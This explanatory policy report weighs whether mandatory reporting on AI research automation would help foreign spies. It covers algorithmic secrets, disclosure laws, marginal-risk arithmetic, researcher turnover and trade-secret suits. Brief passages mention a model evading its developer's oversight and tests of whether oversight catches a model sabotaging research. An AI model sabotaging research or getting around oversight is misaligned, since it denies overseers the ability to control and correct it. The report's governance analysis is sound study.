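# Does mandatory disclosure add to the espionage risk AI companies already face?

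## What do AI companies keep secret, and what would they have to report?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, such as writing code, running experiments and testing new models. The companies that build the most capable systems already give them a growing share of this work, and some legislators and researchers want to make the companies report how much. One objection is that these reports would help foreign spies. A foreign intelligence service now has to piece together what an AI company is doing from rumour and stolen fragments. An official report would supply a precise account at regular intervals, from people who may face penalties for lying, and the service could use it to choose what to steal and to judge how hard its own country must compete. Defenders of reporting reply that the valuable knowledge leaks anyway, because researchers change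 employers and talk to friends, companies publish papers, rivals train models on the outputs of other companies' models, and hackers break in. They argue that a report containing no techniques would add almost nothing to what a capable service can already learn.

Calls for AI companies to report more arise because outsiders can see so little of their work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do research better still. The companies hold most of the evidence on whether that loop has begun, and their voluntary disclosures are patchy. Anthropic has said that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But the think tank IFP notes that evidence on whether this has sped up AI progress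 is mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026. IFP wants companies to share information on automation publicly, and wants Congress to legislate for transparency about how they manage its risks. It also wants US intelligence agencies to counter threats against the same companies, so supporting disclosure doesn't require dismissing the risk of espionage.

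### Algorithmic insights and model weights

The main research secrets at issue are algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but excludes computing hardware, raw data, finished models and general knowledge that is already public.

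RAND's report sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply:

- **Training insights** improve a model before or during its main training. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model after that main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
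- **Inference insights** make a finished model run more cheaply or answer better. Quantisation, for example, cuts costs by storing the model's numbers at lower precision.

All of these examples are public now. The insights that companies currently guard are, for obvious reasons, harder to list.

Such knowledge can substitute for hardware. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). Companies meanwhile increased the computing power used for their leading models about fivefold a year, and the two gains multiply. However, the threefold figure covers both published and secret ideas, and much of that decade's progress appeared in open papers. The figure therefore can't show how much a thief would gain from the ideas that companies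 withhold, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and together they form a very large file. A company can keep that file on a few secured servers and monitor the traffic that leaves them. An insight, by contrast, may fit in a sentence, and it exists in code on developers' machines, in internal documents, in chat threads and in the heads of the people who use it.

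A thief who steals the weights can run the model at once, without doing any research, while one who learns an insight can apply it to every model they train afterwards, if they have the computing power, data and engineers. A rival who had learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would not have gained a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, but could have made all its later models more usable. The two secrets overlap a little, since someone who holds the weights can sometimes work out part of how the company made them. The reporting proposals would not require companies to hand over weights, so the espionage objection has to be about insights or facts about a company's progress.

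### What makes an insight hard to keep

How easily a secret can leak depends most obviously on its size. A new prompt format or tuning trick takes a few sentences to explain, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. The number of people with access matters too. A technique is often useful only once many engineers apply it, and each of them is someone a foreign intelligence service can approach or who might talk carelessly.

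The same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down. A thief can go after whichever is least protected. Outsiders can also infer some insights just by using the product or timing its answers. The idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, was easy for competitors to notice and imitate, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

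Whether an insight is worth stealing also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, which may take weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and the ease of defending it. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop said that the attention mechanism at the core of the transformer is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is the judgement of a small group of specialists (RAND consulted twenty), not a count of real leaks. The example is still fair, because a competent engineer could have started work from a short description.

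### Technique, performance and pace

AI secrets include three kinds of information, about technique, performance and pace, but people who argue about reporting tend not to distinguish them. Suppose a company finds a way to halve the cost of training a model. The method is information about technique, and the fact that it halves the cost is information about performance. Information about pace includes how much computing power the company has devoted to the method, how much of the research its AI systems did, and when the next model will be ready.

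Algorithmic insights belong under technique, whereas most of the proposed reports concern performance and pace. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists proposed disclosures about models that companies use for their own research and engineering. These include the models' scores on public benchmarks, the share of internal computing they use, how long they work without human direction, and the safeguards and staff rules that apply to them. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting figures such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and neither proposal includes disclosing a training recipe.

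Chan and colleagues have governments and outside auditors in mind as the audience, while Charnock and colleagues would split the material into a high-level public report and a fuller private one. Their plan includes an update every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly.

The three kinds are not fully separate. Charnock and colleagues concede that a description of how a company uses its models could show where in the training process it uses them, or alert a competitor to a use it had not thought of. Details of computing allocation could reveal a new training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with summaries, delays and confidential channels, citing mainly similar information that companies have already published. Those publications are decent evidence that companies can tolerate the disclosures,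 but weaker evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could learn from them.

Knowing how well a model performs can also give rivals clues about the technique behind it. A rival that knows an approach works no longer has to wonder whether to try it, and may need only time and computing power to develop its own version.

The defenders' claim that knowledge escapes anyway is strongest for technique, which researchers take with them to new jobs and may be able to describe in a sentence. Figures on pace need not escape in the same way. Few employees may know what share of a company's computing power goes to internal research, no customer can observe it directly, and the figure goes out of date within months. The objectors' better argument is also about pace, because their warning that reports would give away the company's best ideas does not apply to reports that leave those ideas out.

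Outsiders have trouble judging how fast an AI company is progressing, even when it publishes a number. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. An American official who wanted to know what DeepSeek's progress had cost would have valued an audited figure, and a Chinese official would presumably value one from an American company.

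### What the rules require as of December 2026

California and New York have enacted laws that cover companies' internal use of their own models. A European Union code of practice also covers it, and a federal bill is before Congress. The table shows what a company files about internal use under each.

| Rule | What the company files | How often | Who receives it | Public? | Status, December 2026 |
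|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Quarterly | California's Office of Emergency Services | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Summary of risk from internal use | Quarterly | The state regulator | No | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Report on each model, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models | With each model | The EU AI Office | No | In operation; companies choose whether to sign |
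| Federal FRONTIER Act | Summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No | Bill in a House committee |

Besides the confidential summary, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, according to Charnock and colleagues. This includes the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a nearly identical clause on internal use in its framework requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gave the law's effective date as 1 January 2027,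 so the first quarterly summaries under it are still to come.

The European code comes closest to naming AI research automation, because it covers using a model to develop other models. It calls for a description but does not specify any measurements.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a similar federal scheme. The bill defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The quarterly duty would apply to developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They would also have to publish a risk framework and a redacted annual audit of whether they had followed it. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would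 also have to admit licensed outside assessors, who would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months and whose work would expressly cover internal use. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation.

The risk of espionage depends on how many copies of a report exist as well as on what it contains. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would restrict the confidential reports to officials with a specific need to know. But it would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive them, and each office that did so would be another place where a spy could steal them.

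None of these four texts yet requires detailed figures on AI research automation. The quarterly summaries concern catastrophic risk, and a company could describe its assessment without saying what share of its research is done by AI systems. Chan and colleagues similarly concluded in September 2026 that the mandatory frameworks either cover internal research uses inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. So for now, the espionage objection applies much more to proposals than to what companies actually file.

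The federal bill could change that. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it arrived on 23 July. In September its lead author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would make companies disclose, and submit to audits of, their work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build new models with only a small human role. It would override only less strict state laws, whereas the original, according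 to Trahan's office, would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a Republican still in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier AI safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

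## How should the added risk of a report be measured?

Any lawmaker who wants to add figures on AI research automation to these filings has to weigh what a foreign intelligence service would gain from them. That means comparing two futures, one in which companies file the report and one in which they don't. In both, the service goes on recruiting employees, reading papers and breaking into networks. The added risk of the report, also known as its marginal risk, is the difference in expected harm between the two. For one reported item and one adversary, it comes to:

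added risk = (what the adversary learns with the report − what it would learn anyway) × the harm that the extra knowledge allows

Learning something sooner counts as learning more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses the same subtraction for AI that helps officials evaluate tenders, taking the risk of the existing all-human process away from the risk of the new one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the approach generally sensible. They point out that a difference in risk is usually easier to measure than a total, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data.

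The reply that research secrets leak anyway concerns only one term in the formula, which is what the adversary would learn without the report. If this is true, the added risk is smaller, but estimating it still requires knowing how much the report would expose and how much harm that knowledge would do.

The harm from a report depends on who receives the knowledge and how long they would need to act on it. A report could even do good. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. This is stable only if each country can see how far the others have got, so a report on a company's pace might make conflict less likely. The scenario is speculative, but it shows why the public isn't necessarily worse off when an adversary learns something from a report.

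The added risk should also be stated as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a report that doubles a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure adds 0.1 percentage points, while one that raises a 40% chance to 45% adds 5 percentage points.

### One item and one adversary at a time

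Much of the thinking about marginal risk in AI comes from the dispute over whether companies should release model weights openly. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, and examines existing defences. They then present evidence of the added risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and found a low added risk for one and a considerable added risk for the other, so a single verdict on open models would have been wrong about one of them.

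When a report contains a dozen different facts, the added risk of each should be measured separately. Charnock and colleagues argue that a high-level public summary of how a company uses its models would only slightly expand on what companies already publish. OpenAI, for instance, has said that its researchers used its Codex coding tool to monitor and debug a training run. That is a good argument for letting a company report that its models help debug training runs, but it doesn't cover reporting the share of computing power that goes to internal models.

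*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates the sensitivity of each possible metric. It rates benchmark scores as low. It rates tests of whether a company's oversight would catch a model sabotaging its research as low to moderate, because a detailed breakdown could reveal ways to attack. For the distribution of computing power, it suggests confidential reporting, perhaps only as an industry-wide total. Some of these ratings reflect embarrassment or damage to marketing, so they are useful for sorting the metrics but don't estimate what a spy would gain.

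The added risk depends as much on the adversary as on the item disclosed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide attackers into five grades of operational capacity, and a secret that is safe from the lowest grade may be easy for the highest to steal. Researchers who model cyberattacks already take the attacker into account. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a separate model for each combination of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware against small businesses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate the baseline risk from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate what AI adds. The baseline would be hard to estimate for theft of AI companies' secrets, because the victim may never discover a successful theft.

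### A worked example

Suppose a secret has a 10% chance of leaking to a particular adversary each month. At the end of month 3, the company files a report that has a 5% chance of exposing the secret. Suppose also that once the adversary has the secret, it gains nothing from learning it again.

The report can do harm only if the secret has survived the first three months, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. If it has survived, the adversary would wait another ten months on average for a leak (1 ÷ 0.10). The expected time that the adversary gains from the report is therefore:

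0.05 × 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 0.36 months

That is about 11 days. Now suppose that the company guards the secret better, so that the chance of a leak is only 2% a month. The secret is more likely to have survived until the report (94%), and the average wait for a leak is 50 months:

0.05 × 0.98³ × 50 ≈ 2.4 months

The adversary now gains more than six times as much from the same report. This illustrates the defenders' argument that the more a secret leaks anyway, the less a report adds.

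However, the second result includes time gained more than four years into the future, and few AI techniques are likely to stay valuable that long. If the secret becomes worthless after month 12, the report can give the adversary at most nine months of useful knowledge. The average gain from an exposure then falls to (1 − 0.9⁹) ÷ 0.1, or about 6.1 months, in the leaky case, and to (1 − 0.98⁹) ÷ 0.02, or about 8.3 months, in the well-guarded one.

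| Chance of a leak each month | Chance the secret survives to the report | Expected gain if the secret never expires | Expected gain if it expires after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.36 months | 0.22 months |
| 2% | 94% | 2.4 months | 0.39 months |

The gap between the two cases shrinks from more than sixfold to less than twofold, because most of the extra time in the well-guarded case came after the secret had lost its value. When a secret loses its value quickly, people who disagree about the rate of leakage should disagree much less about the added risk. This should somewhat reassure supporters of reporting, since figures on a company's pace go out of date so quickly. But a company that reports every quarter replaces each outdated figure with a current one, so the added risk has to be calculated again for each report.

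An adversary may discover a technique independently, which has the same effect here as a leak. If the well-guarded secret also has a 3% monthly chance of independent discovery, the expected gain falls from 2.4 months to about 0.9, even without an expiry date. If the company writes a more careful report that reduces the chance of exposure from 5% to 1%, every figure in the last two columns falls by four-fifths, whatever the rate of leakage.

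### Leaks to a rival and leaks to a foreign state

When an engineer moves from one American company to another, the new employer may learn a secret without any foreign state learning it. Suppose that the 10% in the example is the monthly chance of a leak to a domestic rival, and that the chance for a foreign intelligence service is 2%. Using the rival's figure for the foreign service would put the added risk at 0.36 months instead of the correct 2.4.

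Leakage at home makes leakage abroad more likely, since a second company that holds the secret is a second target, possibly with weaker security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that whoever obtains a secret can also sell it or pass it on. A foreign intelligence service may also have methods that a law-abiding rival doesn't. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) included cyber intrusions and insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could acquire American algorithmic secrets. The rate of leakage abroad could therefore be higher or lower than the domestic rate, and evidence about job changes within California can't settle which.

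The chance that the report itself exposes a secret also depends on the adversary. A rival that obeys the law learns nothing from a confidential filing, but a foreign intelligence service may steal it. Nearly all of the added risk from a confidential report therefore comes from foreign states, and evidence of domestic leakage is least informative about that risk.

### When a leak makes a report more useful

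The worked example assumes that a report adds no risk once a secret has leaked. This is reasonable if the leak was complete, but many leaks are partial, and a partial leak can raise the added risk of a later report. Suppose a spy learns from a former employee that a company is testing three new training methods, but not whether any of them works. The company later reports that it has halved the cost of training a model to a given standard. This figure doesn't identify a method on its own, but together with the leak it gives the spy good reason to think that at least one of the three is worth copying.

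Williams and colleagues discuss a similar problem with companies' safeguards. Some companies argue that if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, they can weaken their own without making misuse more likely. That is true only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. They think the third is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths may do more harm in combination.

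Something close to the first condition also matters for reports. An intelligence service may not recognise the importance of a leaked fragment in its files until an official document shows it. Even when the service already has a rough estimate of a reported figure, the precise figure can improve that estimate.

Some combinations are harmless. Many fragments will have no connection to anything in the report, and a figure the company has already published gives a spy nothing new to combine. To judge an item, an analyst has to ask what someone who already had the likely leaks could do with it.

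### Many small additions

A legislature might require companies to report a new figure because it adds little to what spies can already learn, then use the same argument a year later to require another, with the first figure now part of the baseline. Risk also accumulates across reports. If each quarterly report has an independent 5% chance of exposing the same secret, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 19%.

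The AI safety literature discusses this question mostly in relation to companies' own safety policies. In October 2025 at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had frameworks that explicitly or implicitly measured risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues object that this could let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. Alternatively, each company might relax its safeguards slightly, with good reasons each time, until the total risk was large without anyone noticing. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's policy provides some protection against this, because the company promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

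*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces part of the problem to the choice of baseline. A company can compare a new model with a world that has only 2023 technology, or with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, each new model may look safe even as the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns against using every available model as a baseline, because some poorly safeguarded models can already cause significant harm.

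*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this criticism by arguing that a company can always pass a test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the post argues, the total rises by 10%. One commenter disputed the post's assumption that each developer accounts for a roughly equal share of the total risk. In the commenter's example, three developers together create an 89% chance of catastrophe, but removing one lowers it by less than three percentage points, because the other two would probably cause it anyway.

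The commenter's example was meant to correct the post's arithmetic, but it also shows that a large risk can have no single contributor that seems to matter. The same can be true of leaks. If a secret has three independent ways out, each with an 80% chance of exposing it, the total chance is 99.2%, and closing any one of them only lowers it to 96%. Adding a report with a 5% chance of exposing the secret raises the total by 0.04 percentage points. If the company closed all three, the same report would add the full five. So the baseline depends partly on the company's own security, and poor security can make almost any disclosure look harmless.

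Lawmakers still have reason to consider the baseline, because keeping a fact out of a report protects nothing if a foreign service already has it, and mainly leaves legislators less well informed than the spies. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh added risk against benefits or account for the downside of withholding a model, and a ban on reporting has a similar downside. The criticism of companies' safety policies, that a company chooses the baseline that excuses its own behaviour, applies only partly to mandatory reports. A legislature can choose a fixed baseline, such as what an adversary could have learned before the first report, and measure everything companies have reported since then against it.

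This reply is strongest for facts that companies have published, because anyone can check that they are public. It is weaker for facts that could have leaked, because a foreign intelligence service may be the only one that knows whether it has them.

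## How much escapes through people who change jobs and talk?

An AI company can take back a departing researcher's laptop and passwords, but the researcher keeps what they have learned. Much of this is tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which settings make a training run unstable. Some of it is knowledge of what does not work, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND include in their description of an algorithmic insight. A company may spend months and a great deal of computing power finding out that a promising method fails. A researcher who changes jobs can spare the new employer that work by mentioning that their old team tried the method, perhaps without realizing they have disclosed anything.

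California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gives employers little power to stop staff from leaving for a competitor. State law voids most non-compete clauses, which would otherwise bar an employee from joining a competitor for a set period. In some other American states, a judge can also block a move because the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets in the new job. California does not recognise this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, as OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) pointed out when a competitor sued. A company can still sue over secrets that a departing employee takes.

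### How many people move

The most current figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's August 2026 analysis. Of the people in these roles who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% joined one of three direct competitors (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). About a fifth of all the leavers specialised in large language models or in systems that combine text with images and other media.

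Some of the researchers who changed jobs were very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind.

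Zeki also reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. These ratios are a poor guide to leakage, because a company that hires 220 people and loses ten has lost as many potential sources as one that hires 20 and loses ten. Retention rates are more useful. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) covered, put retention of employees hired over the previous two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI, so each had lost at least a fifth of its recent hires.

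Engineers also move between AI companies unevenly. SignalFire found that they were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic has therefore had many more chances to learn how these competitors work than they have had to learn about Anthropic. A lawmaker who assumes that every company's secrets leak at the same rate will probably overestimate what outsiders know about a company that people rarely leave.

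Limits on publishing may lead more researchers to leave and take what they know elsewhere. DeepMind's staff losses coincided with stricter rules on what its researchers could publish, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive to scientists who wanted their work to be public. The timing doesn't prove this, and staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned money, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares at companies about to go public.

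### Two disputes over departing staff

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost much of its founding team in a few months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who had all worked there before joining Murati. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported that at least two more researchers were leaving the same week, one of them for OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta in late 2025.

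Murati reportedly told her staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. There is no independent finding on either account.

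Whatever happened with Zoph, three people who knew how OpenAI worked in 2024 helped set up a competitor, then returned to OpenAI knowing what the competitor had tried. Even if they kept every confidence the law required, they would have found it hard to forget which research directions had looked like dead ends.

The lawsuits brought by Elon Musk's company xAI come closer to documenting a loss. In 2025 it accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing its "entire code base" before a planned move to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing that September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that complying with it could incriminate his client in a possible criminal case. Such an order limits what a defendant can do while the case continues, but does not establish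 that he stole anything.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had poached staff to get at xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Her order, which the Daily Journal also quoted, described Li and a second engineer as having transferred source code to their personal devices, with no indication that OpenAI had encouraged them. At this stage of a case a judge generally takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so this is not a finding reached after a trial.

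In June the judge dismissed xAI's amended trade secrets suit against OpenAI for good. She ruled that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). For estimating baseline leakage, this part of the ruling matters more than who won, because a manager can lawfully ask a recruit what they used to work on, and the answer leaves no downloaded file for a court to examine.

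Because the case ended early, the court never had to decide how xAI could have shown that OpenAI used a stolen secret. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, expects this to be one of the hardest problems in such cases. Lawsuits will therefore tend to catch people who copy files but miss those who only remember what they learned, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much knowledge moves.

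### What security specialists fear most

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to compare all the routes by which an insight could leak. Ten of the 20 experts attended in person and the others contributed remotely. Before the workshop, they filled in worksheets on whether each of RAND's five grades of attacker could use various methods of attack, and on how well defences would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these yes-or-no judgements into scores on a five-point scale, then compared each attacker's capability with the strength of the defences to see where the defences were too weak. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

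The resulting catalogue contains 44 methods, seven of which work mainly by influencing or exploiting people. Workshop participants consistently gave these human sources the highest priority. They worried about bribery and blackmail, but also about employees who give something away in a casual conversation, in a conference talk or at a party. The experts considered former employees a feasible source even for the weakest grade of attacker, roughly an amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000.

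Spies can also deliberately draw out the kind of information people let slip at parties, a technique known as elicitation. The spy poses as an interested colleague and steers a technical chat so that the other person volunteers information without realising its value. AI researchers may be especially vulnerable because people in their field value open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

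These are again judgements rather than counts of real leaks, and the panel was weighted towards security. RAND lists three participants under human-intelligence attacks, eight under security engineering or security leadership, and only one under AI research. Such a group is well placed to judge whether a spy could get a researcher to talk, but less so to judge how much a competing laboratory could do with the information. A high feasibility score also can't supply the monthly chance of a leak needed to calculate added risk, because a method can be easy but rarely used.

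Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contained similar warnings. Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets at the leading AI companies, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and wrote that a spy could learn secrets by going to a San Francisco party or looking through an office window. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders have no good way to check whether he was right. He mostly asserted his claims about leaks through social contact without documenting them.

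Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies and reported lax security habits. Its investigators told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. One insider described a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. The investigators found this reasoning baffling, since a thief would not need to reveal what it had stolen. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, also said that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the newspaper reported no evidence for that. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

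Companies may have tightened their security since 2024, so these accounts are better evidence about that period than about the present. Aschenbrenner did not think leakage was inevitable. He pointed out that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though people there had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. He also estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. If he is right, companies could reduce the leakage that defenders of reporting rely on in their argument.

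### How fast such knowledge travelled in older industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of what it was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Staff changed employers, engineers at different firms talked to each other, and suppliers and customers passed information on. AI companies can leak information in the same ways.

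The firms Mansfield studied had two kinds of secret that resemble those of an AI company. How a product works is information about technique. The decision to develop one is closer to information about pace, because a rival who learns of it knows what is coming and roughly when. His numbers are therefore a rough test of the claim that a quarterly report would contain old news.

Suppose that a decision has the same chance of leaking every month. An average wait of 12 months then implies a monthly chance of about 8%, and an average of 18 months implies about 6%. The chance that rivals have heard of the decision within three months is:

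1 − (1 − 1/12)³ ≈ 23%, or 1 − (1 − 1/18)³ ≈ 16%

At that speed, a report filed three months after a decision would arrive before the leak about four times in five. Knowledge probably travels faster between AI companies, which are close together and constantly hire from each other. If the average wait were three months, or a one-in-three chance of a leak each month, the leak would come before the report about 70% of the time, since 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70. Nobody has repeated Mansfield's survey for AI companies in a way that would show which figure is closer to the truth, and it would be worth doing.

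In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, and found that engineers at competing firms routinely traded know-how. An engineer with a problem would call an acquaintance at another mill, who would usually help and expect the favour back. But the trade made sense only when the information was useful to the person asking and not vital to the firm giving it away, and engineers would hold back anything that gave their own firm an important advantage.

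If AI researchers behave the same way, they will share a lot of practical know-how in conversation but hold back some of the most valuable ideas. They will also expect favours in return, which should make it harder for outsiders with nothing to offer to join in. Neither safeguard is reliable, because a researcher can misjudge which ideas are vital, and a spy with a good technical education can offer enough to seem like a worthwhile contact.

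### From a competitor to a foreign state

Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge moving between American companies. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer listed companies from which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind recruit, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe, and the list included no Chinese company. Kahn and Goldman write that Chinese AI companies do not compete for the same pool of talent. That may be slightly too strong, since Zeki found that the Chinese company ByteDance's share of AI hiring was growing in the Asia-Pacific region, where DeepMind opened a laboratory in Singapore in late 2025. But ByteDance could hire more people there without taking any from DeepMind.

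The staffing data, the xAI lawsuits and the workshop do not show that secrets reach foreign states through employees' talk. Showing this would require tracing a secret from an employee to an intelligence officer, or to a foreign laboratory that could not have worked it out alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give historical examples of people who passed secrets to foreign governments for money or out of conviction, such as the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, but these were government and military employees. Prosecutors have charged technology workers with stealing AI secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies, but those cases centre on copied files rather than talk.

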